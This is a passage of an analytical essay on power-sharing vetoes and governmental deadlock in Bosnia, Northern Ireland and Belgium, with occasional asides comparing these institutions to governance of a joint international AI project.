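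In April 2006, parliament rejected a package of constitutional reforms that would have moved some functions from the entities to the central government, despite American and European support for it. JURIST's *Bosnia constitutional process in disarray after reforms rejected* (2006) reports that 26 of the 42 members of the House of Representatives voted for the package, two short of the required two-thirds. Some critics wanted a bigger change and opposed the package because it kept too much of the ethnic voting system, but their opposition helped keep the existing rules in place.

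### A foreign official who could pass the laws himself

The Dayton agreement created the High Representative to oversee its civilian provisions, but the office at first had little power to compel anyone. In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations that supervises the agreement, met in Bonn and endorsed a much broader interpretation of the office's powers. Under these "Bonn powers", the High Representative could enact laws that parliament had failed to pass and remove officials who obstructed the peace agreement.

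Early holders used the powers freely. Carlos Westendorp, a Spanish diplomat, imposed a citizenship law in 1997 and a national flag in 1998, after local politicians failed to agree on either. In 1999 he dismissed Nikola Poplašen, the elected president of Republika Srpska. On one day in 2004, one of his successors, the British politician Paddy Ashdown, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb politicians and officials over the failure to arrest war crimes suspects.

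The case for the Bonn powers is that they changed the default outcome. A party that blocked a bill could no longer be sure of keeping the existing arrangements, because the High Representative might impose something it liked less than the bill. The country acquired common symbols and new state institutions that its parliament might not have created for years. It has stayed at peace since 1995, although foreign troops have been there throughout and probably deserve much of the credit.

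Critics reply that local leaders no longer had to compromise. A Serb politician who privately accepted a reform could vote against it, let the High Representative impose it and keep the support of nationalist voters. A Bosniak politician who wanted a stronger state could wait for the High Representative to act instead of offering the Serbs something in return. David Chandler had already objected in *Bosnia: Faking Democracy after Dayton* (2000) that international rule was making Bosnian elections meaningless.

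If the critics were right, leaders should have compromised more once the High Representative stepped back. The office imposed far fewer laws from 2006, yet Bahtić-Kunrath counted 97 rejections in one house over the next four years. This is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, but it isn't decisive, because politicians had learned their habits under the earlier system and could still hope the High Representative would intervene. In September 2009 the High Representative, Valentin Inzko, did impose eight laws. Dodik publicly rejected them and threatened to withdraw all Serb representatives from the state government. Bahtić-Kunrath observes that Inzko could do little in response because he had less international support than his predecessors.

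Arbitration over the town of Brčko had a much narrower scope. The negotiators at Dayton could not agree which entity should have the area, so they accepted binding arbitration on that one question. In March 1999 the arbitrators made it a self-governing district under the state instead of giving it to either side. Foreign officials and troops helped carry out the award, so its success was not purely legal. But the parties had consented in advance to a ruling on a defined dispute, which they had never done for the laws that later High Representatives imposed.

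### People who belong to none of the three groups

Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish. Neither could stand for the presidency or sit in the House of Peoples, because the constitution reserves those places for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* in December 2009 that the rules discriminated against them. The judges accepted that reserving places for the three peoples had helped to stop a brutal war, but found that fourteen years later this no longer justified excluding everyone else completely.

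Bahtić-Kunrath estimated that the excluded group, which includes the children of mixed marriages, made up roughly 7 per cent of the population, though Bosnia had no post-war census at the time. The rules also exclude some members of the three peoples because of where they live. A Serb in the Federation or a Bosniak in Republika Srpska cannot join the presidency.

Bosnia is legally bound to carry out the judgment but still had not done so when Begić wrote in 2024, despite further similar rulings. A constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the House of Representatives and must also pass entity voting, so the parties that hold the reserved places have to vote to open them to others. Croat leaders tied the reform to their own demand for a guarantee that the more numerous Bosniak voters could not choose the Croat member of the presidency. The people the rules exclude have no comparable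 veto to bargain with. They could at least go to an international court, a remedy that states left out of a joint AI project would probably lack.

The European Court of Human Rights has since declined to go further than its 2009 judgment, which still stands. In 2023 a chamber of seven judges upheld a complaint that the ethnic and territorial rules also restricted whom citizens could vote for. The Grand Chamber reversed this in *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), declaring the application inadmissible partly because the applicant was not a victim of the alleged violation.

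### Dodik's conviction and the search for a new High Representative

By 2023 Dodik was president of Republika Srpska. He refused to recognise the German politician Christian Schmidt as High Representative because the UN Security Council had not endorsed his appointment. Schmidt annulled two laws meant to stop the entity from applying the Constitutional Court's rulings and publishing the High Representative's decisions. Schmidt also made it a crime to defy the High Representative, but Dodik signed the two laws anyway.

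In February 2025 a state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years. The entity's assembly responded by barring state police, prosecutors and courts from its territory, but the Constitutional Court struck down those laws. The sentence became final in August. Dodik paid a fine instead of going to prison, and the state election commission ended his presidency. By October the assembly had repealed the laws challenging the state's authority, and the United States had lifted its sanctions on Dodik. Siniša Karan, from Dodik's party, won the early election to replace him.

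The High Representative prevailed over the country's most powerful Serb politician, but only with the help of Bosnian courts and election officials. A decree had earlier removed Poplašen from the same post. Going through the courts took two years and nearly split the state's legal system, but the dispute ended without large-scale violence.

Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. The Peace Implementation Council's Steering Board had to choose a successor but could not reach a consensus, as Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) reported in June. The United States and Italy wanted the Italian diplomat Antonio Zanardi Landi, while France, Germany and Britain preferred a Frenchman, René Troccaz. Slobodna Bosna's *Sarajevo u centru diplomatske bitke* (2026) found that the two sides still disagreed on 1 December. They were deadlocked over an office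 meant to break Bosnia's deadlocks. The same could happen with an arbiter for an AI project if the members had to agree on each appointment.

Louis Crishock, an American diplomat who had been Schmidt's deputy, has run the office since 1 July. Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026) reproduces the board's conditions. He acts under the board's political guidance, and the board promised to give him "explicit" powers and instructions if anyone challenged earlier decisions. On a strict reading, he would need approval to act from the governments on the board, which cannot agree on who should hold the job.

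Crishock insists that he is exercising the full mandate. In October, the journalist Šajinović argued in *OHR ostao bez prvog čovjeka, ali pravi problem je mnogo veći* (2026) that even a permanent successor would have no real power without joint foreign backing. Ana Trišić Babić, who served as acting president of Republika Srpska after Dodik's removal, argued in Politika's *Високи представник више не би требало да има никакву улогу у БиХ* (2026) that the High Representative should no longer have any role.

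The next dispute, already under way, is over Bosnia's other arbiter, the Constitutional Court. Foreign judges hold three of its nine seats, much as Cyprus's court had a neutral president. The assembly of Republika Srpska wants the foreign judges removed and has left the entity's own seats on the court vacant. According to Faktor's *Crishock otkrio dokle su stigle konsultacije o novom visokom predstavniku*, Crishock replied on 2 December that anyone who wanted to change the court should propose a constitutional amendment in the state parliament, and he urged the assembly to fill its seats.

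## Northern Ireland: a government either side can bring down

Bosnia's parties mostly block laws one at a time, while the state government keeps working. In Northern Ireland, the largest party on either side can also bring down the whole government by resigning. Northern Ireland has lacked a full government for more than a third of the 27 years since ministers first took office in December 1999. Even so, political violence has not returned to anything near its earlier level.

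Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom. Unionists, most of them Protestant, want to keep it there, while nationalists, most of them Catholic, want a united Ireland. Thirty years of conflict killed more than 3,500 people before the British and Irish governments and most of the local parties reached the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998. Unlike the Cypriots at Zurich, the local parties took part in the negotiations, and 71 per cent of Northern Ireland's voters approved the agreement in a referendum. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) campaigned against it. Within a few years the DUP was the largest unionist party, and the government could not exist without it.

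### The joint office and the cross-community vote

The First Minister and the deputy First Minister have equal powers despite their titles, and neither can act alone. The Assembly, which sits at Stormont in Belfast, originally elected them as a pair. Since the 2006 St Andrews Agreement, the parties have nominated them instead. In practice, the largest party chooses the First Minister and the largest party from the opposite side chooses the deputy. If either resigns, the other loses office too.

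Each member of the Assembly registers as unionist, nationalist or other. Some decisions, including the budget and the choice of Speaker, always need a cross-community vote. To pass, they need either a majority of all votes, with majorities among both unionists and nationalists, or 60 per cent of all votes, with at least 40 per cent among both unionists and nationalists. The 2022 election produced 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. If all 90 voted, 54 votes would be enough under the 60 per cent rule, provided they included at least 15 unionists and 14 nationalists.

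Any three ministers can also demand a cross-community vote within the executive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Petitions of Concern*, a 2014 paper by the legal scholar Alex Schwartz.

### Choosing ministries without a coalition deal

Most countries with several parties in government need weeks of bargaining over who gets which ministry. Northern Ireland instead uses a formula named after the Belgian lawyer Victor D'Hondt. In each round, officials divide each party's seats by one more than the number of ministries it already holds. The party with the highest result picks any ministry still free.

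Suppose four parties have 30, 24, 13 and 9 seats, and there are seven ministries to fill.

| Round | Party A | Party B | Party C | Party D | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 24 | 13 | 9 | A |
| 2 | 15 | 24 | 13 | 9 | B |
| 3 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 9 | A |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 9 | C |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 6.5 | 9 | B |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 6.5 | 9 | A |
| 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 9 | D |

Party A gets three ministries, B gets two, and C and D get one each. No party had to accept another as a partner or agree on who should run the schools. The drawback is that the parties can enter government together without agreeing on what it should do.

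The justice ministry is an exception. Neither side trusted the other with the police and the courts, so the Assembly chooses the justice minister by a cross-community vote. The post has usually gone to the Alliance Party, whose members register as neither unionist nor nationalist.

A party can refuse a ministry, and the choice then passes to the next party in line. The Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) and the nationalist Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) both stayed out in 2016, and the executive formed without them. But no such rule covers the two top posts. If the party entitled to one refuses to nominate anyone, the post stays empty and there is no executive.

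### The petition of concern

Any 30 members of the Assembly can sign a "petition of concern", which makes a decision subject to a cross-community vote. The petition was supposed to protect each community from being outvoted on matters vital to that community, but the rules originally let members use it on any subject. McCulloch (2017), in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*, calls this a permissive veto. A restrictive veto, such as North Macedonia's, covers only listed subjects like language and education.

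Members tabled seven petitions of concern between 1998 and 2003, 33 in the 2007–11 Assembly and 118 in the 2011–16 Assembly. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* counts 115 for the last period and reports DUP signatures on 86 of them. Most of that term's petitions came after its first two years, for which the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Additional info on petitions of concern* recorded only 16.

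Much of the increase came from one dispute over cuts to welfare benefits. A petition can target a single amendment, and the DUP tabled 46 of them against amendments to the 2015 Welfare Reform Bill. It could do this alone because it had 38 seats, and no other party had the 30 needed. Sinn Féin, the nationalist party historically linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA), joined the SDLP and the Greens in two more. The bill accounts for about four in ten of the term's petitions.

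McCulloch counted topics instead and found 33. About 70 per cent were subjects a restrictive veto would also have covered, such as an Irish-language school or the Union flag on driving licences. Another 12 per cent were equality questions with no inherent unionist or nationalist side, including same-sex marriage. The remaining 18 per cent looked partisan. The DUP and Sinn Féin had both used petitions to protect their own members from investigation.

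She concluded that the complaints about abuse were valid but somewhat overstated. She also cited research showing that the Scottish Parliament, which has wider powers and no such veto, passed only eight more laws than the Assembly over the same period. The comparison is weakened by treating all laws as equally important and leaving out any bill that ministers dropped because a petition was certain, but it is still evidence against the idea that the veto halted lawmaking.

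McCulloch wanted to leave the subjects of petitions unrestricted, make petitioners give reasons and require signatures from more than one party. In 2017 the Assembly shrank from 108 members to 90 while the threshold stayed at 30 signatures. The DUP won only 28 seats, so it could no longer petition alone. A 2022 law then required signatures from more than one party and a second confirmation by 30 members after 14 days. It also ruled out petitions on disciplinary motions and on motions with no legal effect.

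In January 2026, the Assembly still had not introduced the standing orders needed to put this reform into practice. That month, unionists used a petition to defeat a non-binding motion seeking observer status in the European Parliament, the kind of motion the reform was meant to exempt. agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* describes this as the first successful petition since November 2015, when the DUP blocked same-sex marriage.

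In June another petition delayed a vote on raising the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14, as the Irish Examiner's *Delay to vote on age of criminal responsibility* reported. A third petition, on 24 November, targeted a bill on staffing Irish-language schools. The DUP won 25 seats in 2022, so it now needs at least five signatures from other members to bring a petition. The reform has given smaller unionist parties a say over when to use the veto, but they have often been willing to sign.

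Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026) reports Schwartz's new calculations of how the rules affect each party's voting power. He counts how often a party could change the result by switching sides, across every possible combination of yes and no votes. Compared with simple majority voting, cross-community rules increase only the DUP's voting power. They reduce Alliance's by about 41 percentage points, because its members belong to neither of the blocs whose consent is required. The method assumes that every combination is equally likely, which is untrue in the Assembly, so it is a better measure of the rules' fairness than of any party's real influence.

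Schwartz would presume that subjects such as flags, language and national identity justify a petition, but would allow a challenge where the other community would suffer no appreciable harm. This would probably require some judicial supervision, perhaps by a panel that rules quickly. Bosnia's vital-interest veto is subject to similar review by judges, and politicians there have hardly used it.

### Why parties leave instead of voting no

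A petition can block action by the Assembly, but it cannot force the Assembly to act or change a decision made in London or Brussels. Leaving the executive can put pressure on everyone at once, which is why parties have used it to pursue demands that no petition could achieve.

The right to leave belongs in practice to only two parties, the largest on each side. It also needs no cross-community vote, no signatures from other parties and no stated harm to a community. And it is fairly safe. When the executive falls, the rival party does not get to govern alone. Power passes to British ministers or to civil servants, an outcome that each side has found easier to live with than losing an important dispute. (Members walking out of a joint AI project would have no obvious equivalent.)

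### Three collapses and three kinds of caretaker

The first long breakdown began in October 2002, when police raided Sinn Féin's offices at Stormont over an alleged IRA spy ring. Unionists, already angry that the IRA had not finished giving up its weapons, threatened to leave the government, and the British government suspended the institutions before they could. The spying case later collapsed, and one of the accused turned out to have been a British agent.

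Under direct rule, British ministers took over the departments and Parliament in London made the laws. Decisions still got made, but the people making them had no voters in Northern Ireland. The DUP and Sinn Féin overtook their more moderate rivals at the 2003 election. The IRA completed its disarmament in 2005, and Sinn Féin agreed to support the police in early 2007. London and Dublin had also warned that they would work more closely together if the parties failed to agree, which unionists did not want. The DUP and Sinn Féin entered government together in May 2007.

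The St Andrews deal removed London's standing power to suspend the institutions, so the next collapse left a gap in government. Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin resigned as deputy First Minister on 9 January 2017. He said he resigned over how the First Minister, the DUP's Arlene Foster, had handled a renewable heating scheme whose badly designed subsidies threatened to cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Coulter and Shirlow (2018) argue that Brexit was the deeper cause, because it reopened the question of which state Northern Ireland should belong to. Sinn Féin also wanted an Irish-language law that the DUP would not accept.

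This time London chose not to bring back direct rule. Civil servants ran the departments without ministers, and in 2018 the courts ruled that officials had no power to approve a large waste incinerator. Parliament then passed a law allowing them to take some decisions in the public interest. It also passed the region's budgets, but larger decisions were delayed. Days after McGuinness resigned, an inquiry recommended compensation for people abused as children in institutions, and the survivors had to wait until Parliament legislated for it in November 2019.

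Parliament also gave the DUP more to lose from the collapse. In July 2019 it voted to legalise same-sex marriage and liberalise abortion in Northern Ireland unless the executive returned by 21 October. Unionists recalled the Assembly on the last day, too late to stop either change. The DUP had blocked same-sex marriage with a petition four years earlier, but the collapse let Parliament decide. The executive returned in January 2020, after both main parties had lost votes in a British general election and while nurses were on strike. The deal that restored it promised language legislation, extra money and petition reform.

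The DUP caused the third collapse. Its First Minister, Paul Givan, resigned in February 2022 to protest against post-Brexit checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. Sinn Féin became the largest party in May, and the DUP then refused to nominate a deputy First Minister or help elect a Speaker, so the Assembly could not work at all.

A new law at least kept some ministers in their departments. PoliticsHome's *Could history be about to repeat itself in Northern Ireland* describes a window of up to 24 weeks for negotiations before a new election is due. The remaining ministers could manage existing policy during that time, but without an executive they could not agree a budget or approve anything controversial. They left office in October 2022, and civil servants took over again while the UK government set the budget and repeatedly postponed the election. Public-sector pay fell behind, and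 more than 100,000 workers went on strike in January 2024. The DUP returned the next month, after the UK government had eased the trade checks and offered a package worth £3.3 billion.

Even a functioning executive can fail to pass a budget. The law then lets the finance department's senior official release up to 75 per cent of the previous year's total, rising to 95 per cent from the end of July. Cyprus had no such rule when its tax law expired. The Northern Irish rule keeps hospitals open, but it also makes agreement less urgent.

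### Two governments that keep returning to the table

Outside governments helped to end all three breakdowns. For *‘Bumps in the road ahead’*, McCulloch and McEvoy interviewed about twenty officials between 2016 and 2018 on crises in Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Iraq. In Northern Ireland, the British and Irish governments mostly used what the two scholars call a light touch, convening talks, drafting texts and offering reforms but leaving the parties to decide. Agreements followed in 2006, 2010, 2014 and 2015.

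The interviews suggest a trade-off between ending the present crisis and teaching the parties to manage without help. An Irish official said, "I don’t think we have an exit strategy". Just over a year after the 2015 deal, McGuinness resigned, which surprised both governments. The mediators had settled disputes over welfare, policing and parades, but either party could still walk out. It is hard to tell whether heavier pressure would have worked better. Bosnia came under more pressure and is no closer to governing itself smoothly.

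London's neutrality was also in doubt by then, because Theresa May's Conservative government depended on DUP votes in Parliament from 2017 to 2019. McCulloch and McEvoy found that this pact with the DUP had soured relations between the local parties.

### What the Agreement did for peace

Political violence killed nearly 500 people in 1972. In recent years it has usually killed only a few people a year. This decline is the strongest argument for the settlement, and many people in Northern Ireland would accept a great deal of paralysis in exchange for it.

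The Agreement was not the only reason violence fell, though. The IRA and the main loyalist groups, which fought on the unionist side, declared ceasefires in 1994. Deaths fell from almost 90 in 1993 to about ten in 1995, three years before the Agreement, although the IRA broke its ceasefire for part of 1996 and 1997. Neither the IRA nor the British army had been able to win, and Sinn Féin's leaders had been looking for a political route for years. The British and Irish governments had cooperated on the conflict since the 1980s.

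An earlier power-sharing executive took office in January 1974 and fell that May to a strike by unionist workers, while the violence continued. Its arrangements were much like those of 1998, but in 1974 the IRA was still fighting and most unionist voters rejected the deal. The 1998 Agreement also came with prisoner releases, police reform and a procedure for disarmament, so researchers cannot easily separate the effects of these measures from those of a shared cabinet.

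Violence did not surge during the long collapses of the executive that began in 2002, 2017 and 2022, which suggests that peace did not depend on ministers from both sides meeting every week. Power sharing may still have helped, because neither community faced rule by the other during those years, and republicans could expect a share of power again whenever the parties agreed. The guarantee against domination may have mattered more than the executive's daily work.

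Northern Ireland's power-sharing government has a poor record when judged by its capacity to make decisions. Loughran and Haughey (2024) note in *Public opinion and consociationalism in Northern Ireland* that scholars who once praised the region as a success now discuss it among the failures.

### The reform plans of 2026

The executive restored in 2024 was still in place in November 2026, but it could not agree a budget. That month, Chris Bryant, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, warned of an "impending crisis", according to The Irish Times' *Northern Secretary ‘does not detect’ conditions for a united Ireland poll* (2026). In September, The Irish Times' *Stormont failure to agree budget is ‘catastrophic’ for public services* (2026) reported that the think tank Pivotal had found about 40 per cent of planned social homes were stalled.

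At least some members of both main parties have again considered leaving the government. Speculation grew in August that Sinn Féin would leave. In October a second DUP politician urged the party to withdraw its deputy First Minister in order to remove Sinn Féin's First Minister, Michelle O'Neill, according to The Irish Times' *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont* (2026).

For years the parties with this power had little interest in giving it up. Soon after power sharing returned in 2024, Sinn Féin and the DUP helped defeat an SDLP motion expressing shame at the repeated collapses, by 47 votes to 33 (Black, *Sinn Féin, DUP and TUV accused of ‘blocking Assembly reform’*). Sinn Féin has since changed its position. Its plan, which Emerson calls opt-out power sharing, would let a smaller party take the place of a larger one that refused office (Emerson, 2026, *Sinn Féin’s plans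 for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they’re being ignored*). Sinn Féin now holds the senior title and has more to lose from a DUP walkout than it did in 2017.

The SDLP published a similar plan in November. It would pass nominations for the top two posts to the next eligible party and let the executive form only around an agreed programme, according to 4ni's *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate* (2026). The party wants the British and Irish governments to convene talks before the Assembly election due in May 2027. The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, planned to ask his British counterpart in September to consider removing the veto over forming an executive, according to The Irish Times' *Martin to raise North parties’ blocking veto at Burnham meeting* (2026).

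Passing a refused nomination to the next party in line would extend the rule for ministries to the top two posts. It would make a collapse much harder, but it could produce a government that most unionists or most nationalists had not voted for. On the 2022 results, a refusal by the DUP, which won 25 seats, would pass its post to the UUP, which won nine, and a refusal by Sinn Féin, which won 27, would pass its post to the SDLP, which won eight. The threat of being replaced might be enough to keep the large parties in the executive. If not, the executive would survive, but without the consent that the 1998 Agreement made it depend on.

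## Belgium: long deadlocks with working regional governments

When Northern Ireland's executive collapsed, British ministers or civil servants had to run the region. Belgium went 541 days without a new federal government in 2010–11, and no outside power stepped in. Schools stayed open and buses kept running, largely because other elected Belgian governments were in charge of them.

Most Belgians speak Dutch and live in Flanders, in the north. French speakers are the majority in Wallonia, in the south, and in Brussels, which is officially bilingual. *The paradox of federalism and its many (friendly) faces* (Vandenberghe and Maréchal, 2026) describes how a small French-speaking elite ran the country after its foundation in 1830. As voting rights widened, Dutch speakers slowly became the political majority too, and French speakers began to fear a state run by Flanders. Between 1970 and 2011,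 six reforms gave both sides autonomy and guaranteed French speakers a say in the central government.

### Equal cabinets and double majorities

The federal cabinet must have as many French-speaking as Dutch-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister. The cabinet decides by consensus, so the smaller language group cannot be outvoted there. The rule sets no minimum for the ministers' support among voters. In the 2014 cabinet, the only French-speaking party filled half the posts with about a third of the French-speaking seats.

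The Constitute Project's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)* requires a special majority for laws on the structure of the state. In each house, most members of each language group must be present, and a majority of the votes cast in each group must be in favor. The yes votes must also make up two-thirds of all votes cast. Flemish members alone therefore cannot move the language border or change the powers of the regions, however many seats they win.

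Belgium has two overlapping kinds of self-government. Its three regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels) handle matters such as transport, housing and economic policy. Its three communities (Flemish, French and German-speaking) run education, culture and broadcasting. The federal government keeps defence, justice, most of social security and the main taxes.

### The alarm bell

An ordinary bill needs only a simple majority, which the Flemish members could supply by themselves. French speakers' main protection is the "alarm bell", which lets three-quarters of a language group suspend a bill with a motion declaring that it could "gravely damage relations between the Communities". The cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, then has thirty days to give an opinion. The house votes on that opinion or on the bill, which the government may have amended.

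A language group can use the alarm bell only once for each bill, and never for a budget, so it cannot use it as leverage the way the Turkish Cypriots used their tax veto.

Formally, a determined majority only has to wait a month. But ministers who cannot agree on an opinion may have to resign, which is why Cornet (2008) describes the bell as mainly a deterrent. The group that rings the bell also takes a risk, because it may bring down a cabinet in which its own parties hold half the posts.

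That risk shaped the long dispute over Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, an electoral district that joined Brussels to Dutch-speaking suburbs and let French speakers in those suburbs vote for Brussels politicians. Belgium's constitutional court found fault with the district in 2003. On 7 November 2007, Flemish members of a parliamentary committee outvoted their French-speaking colleagues and approved a bill to split it.

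French-speaking politicians used a slower procedure instead of the alarm bell. Under it, any other parliament in the country can declare, by a three-quarters vote, that a bill seriously harms its interests. The two parliaments then have sixty days to negotiate. If they fail, the Senate has thirty days to advise a committee of federal and regional ministers, which has another thirty to find a consensus. The committee's decisions are not binding, and the bill goes ahead when the time runs out.

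The French Community's parliament started this procedure first. Its 120 days ended on 8 May 2008, and the next day the assembly of Brussels's French speakers began another round. Parliamentary holidays did not count toward the time limit, so the Senate still had the case in November. Cornet pointed out that the Walloon and German-speaking parliaments could each start the procedure next. The bill was delayed for almost two and a half years.

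The government fell over the issue in April 2010. Flemish parties tried to bring the bill to a vote on 29 April, and the French-speaking parties finally triggered the alarm bell, as the blog post *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010) reported that day. According to the Chambre des représentants' *Compte rendu intégral* (2010), the Flemish nationalist Ben Weyts that evening proposed a resolution instead, telling the government to hold the coming election with the district split. He reminded French speakers that the alarm bell could not stop a resolution. The chamber refused to treat it as urgent.

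Parliament was dissolved about a week later, before the thirty days were up, and the cabinet had already resigned. The best-known use of the bell therefore provides little evidence about whether an equal cabinet can settle such a dispute in a month.

### Whether a delay works better than a veto

The alarm bell procedure has been used only a handful of times since 1970. A related procedure, which protects religious and philosophical minorities, has been used just as rarely. In a Belgian Senate document from 2019–20, a member says that this second procedure was last started in 1985 and asks whether it is still relevant.

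Politicians rarely ring the alarm bell, perhaps because it deters harmful bills, because ringing it is too dangerous, or because they have an easier way to get the same delay. The district dispute supports the last two explanations. French speakers had a strong grievance from 2007 and still chose the procedure that didn't threaten the government. Bosnian politicians likewise preferred entity voting to the vital-interest veto.

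Deterrence is harder to judge, because nobody has counted the bills that Flemish members considered and dropped. The bell did not deter them from voting alone in committee in 2007, but they did not get the bill through the full chamber. In the subtitle of *De Alarmbel*, Vuye (2008) asks the legal question well, which is whether the bell is a conciliation procedure or a bolt on the door.

One advantage of a delay over an absolute veto is that the minority has a reason to bargain, because the majority can eventually vote. This advantage disappears if opponents can keep starting new delays. The alarm bell can be used only once per bill, but one parliament after another can invoke the slower procedure. This gave French speakers something close to an absolute veto until they ran out of assemblies to invoke it.

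### The 541 days

Eleven parties won seats in the chamber in the election of 13 June 2010, and none held a fifth of them. The two largest were the Flemish nationalist N-VA, with 27 of 150, and the French-speaking Socialists, with 26. They disagreed about regional powers, the electoral district and how to reduce the deficit. A new government took office only on 6 December 2011.

In the meantime Yves Leterme's outgoing cabinet stayed on as a caretaker, which by convention handles current business and urgent matters but starts no new policy. Its work went well beyond routine administration. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2010. Parliament, which was sitting normally, first released money month by month based on the previous budget and later passed a full budget for 2011. Parliament also backed sending fighter jets to Libya. In October 2011 the caretaker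 government bought the Belgian arm of the failing bank Dexia for €4 billion.

But they could not choose between the parties' competing plans. Pension reform, labour reform and a lasting plan for the public finances had to wait. On 25 November 2011 the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded Belgium's debt, and the negotiators agreed on a budget the next day. They had already settled the language questions in October, so market pressure was not the only reason for progress. Still, after almost a year and a half, pressure from lenders produced a budget deal within hours, although the constitution set no deadline for one.

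### Paying for agreement with powers

The October deal split the electoral district but let voters in six suburbs keep choosing Brussels candidates. It also gave the regions and communities responsibility for child benefits and parts of health care and labour policy, along with more control over taxes. Flemish negotiators had not originally asked for responsibility for child benefits, but the money involved was large enough to help secure the agreement.

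Earlier disputes had ended in much the same way. The Forum of Federations traces the reforms of 1970, 1980, 1988 and 1993 partly to the negotiations that Belgian parties need to form coalitions. A typical package met a Flemish demand for control over culture and a Walloon demand for control over the economy, which left the central government with fewer responsibilities.

Vandenberghe and Maréchal cite two other Belgian political scientists, Didier Caluwaerts and Min Reuchamps, who argue that this cannot go on forever because each transfer leaves fewer powers and less money for the next package deal. They add that politicians transfer the easy subjects first, so their successors inherit the disputes over social security and wages. The federal government's share of public spending fell from 45 per cent in 1995 to 35 per cent in 2018, which fits their argument. Taking powers back would be difficult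 too, because it also requires a majority in each language group.

Vandenberghe and Maréchal nevertheless found little sign that the transfers were breaking up the country. Support for independence among Flemish voters was 2.5 per cent in 2003, after five reforms. It rose to 11.9 per cent in 2010, during the worst of the dispute, and fell to 6.4 per cent by 2014. Several mainstream parties now want some powers returned to the centre. Flemish nationalist parties have held half the seats in the Flemish parliament since 2024, but surveys suggest that most of their voters choose them for reasons other than independence. Bart De Wever, a Flemish nationalist, is now prime minister of Belgium.

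The finding only partly answers Caluwaerts and Reuchamps because it concerns separatism and conflict, and a country can avoid both while its leaders run out of things to trade.

### Whether autonomy makes deadlock affordable

Before 2007, Belgian parties usually formed a government in less than two months. The average between 1946 and 2003 was 53 days.

| Election | Government took office | Days |
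|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2007 | 21 December 2007 | 194 |
| 13 June 2010 | 6 December 2011 | 541 |
| 25 May 2014 | 11 October 2014 | 139 |
| 26 May 2019 | 1 October 2020 | 494 |
| 9 June 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 239 |

Caretakers ran the federal government for 1,485 days between 2007 and 2020. In March 2020, during the 2019–20 talks, parliament had to give a minority cabinet full authority to deal with the pandemic, which suggests that there are limits to what a caretaker government can handle.

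Autonomy clearly limited the damage. The regional and community governments had their own ministers, parliaments and budgets, so a Flemish school or a Walloon road project did not depend on a federal coalition. The less pleasant possibility is that deadlock lasts longer because it costs less. Party leaders in the 1970s faced a stoppage across nearly all of government if they failed to agree, while their successors faced one in a smaller part of it. (States that kept their own AI programmes alongside a joint one might feel equally little hurry.)

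The timing doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Vandenberghe and Maréchal note that formation times fell between the reforms of 1988–89 and 2001, when the regions gained some of their most important powers. The sharp rise came in 2007, six years after a fairly modest reform. In 2014, just after the large sixth reform, the parties needed only 139 days to form a government. A splintered party system would also explain long negotiations, and the two causes are hard to separate in one country.

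Belgian governments have also become more stable once in office. The country had 13 cabinets between 1968 and 1981, but only eight in the two decades after 1999. Research on more than 1,000 cabinet disputes from 1979 to 2018 found that disputes between the language groups became less frequent. Since 1999, such disputes have brought down only one coalition, Leterme's in 2010. The long negotiations may explain some of this stability, if parties now settle before taking office what they used to fight about afterwards.

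Autonomy gives less protection where Belgium has to act as one country. On EU matters that involve regional powers, the federal and regional governments must agree on a position, and Belgium abstains if they can't. Belgium abstained in only 25 of 1,397 public votes in the EU Council between 2010 and early 2023, and voted in favour in 97.7 per cent. Those figures exclude decisions taken by unanimity behind closed doors. In 2016 the Walloon parliament held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada, even though Belgium had a fully working federal government.

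### When the region itself has no government

The Brussels region has recently had a deadlock of its own. Its parliament has 72 French-speaking and 17 Dutch-speaking members, and a government needs a majority in both groups. Nine Dutch-speaking members, about a tenth of the parliament, can therefore block a government.

After the election of 9 June 2024, the parties in Brussels could not agree on a coalition that both the French-speaking and Dutch-speaking sides would accept. The French-speaking Socialists refused to govern with the N-VA, which several Dutch-speaking parties wanted to include. Early in 2026, the centrist Yvan Verougstraete quit as leader of the talks, complaining of 19 months of "taboos and vetoes", according to Belga News Agency's *Verougstraete quits as formateur in Brussels government negotiations* (2026). He warned that the region's existence was at risk.

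Seven parties reached a deal on 12 February 2026, 613 days after the vote. They held 46 of the French-speaking seats and exactly nine of the Dutch-speaking ones (Brussels Signal, *Brussels agrees on government after 613 days of deadlock*, 2026). The ministers took their oaths two days later. The Dutch text of the agreement appeared six days after the French one (The Brussels Times, *Dutch-language Brussels government deal now available*, 2026).

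The outgoing regional ministers had stayed on as caretakers, and the federal government, the communities and the city's 19 municipalities kept working. But none of them could take over the region's decisions on transport, housing or public works. Euronews (2026) reported that the heavily indebted region had paused several investment projects and frozen subsidies to charities and cultural organisations. The new coalition's first priority was to balance the budget by 2029, which had become harder while the parties argued.

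## Evidence from many countries, and Burundi's shared army

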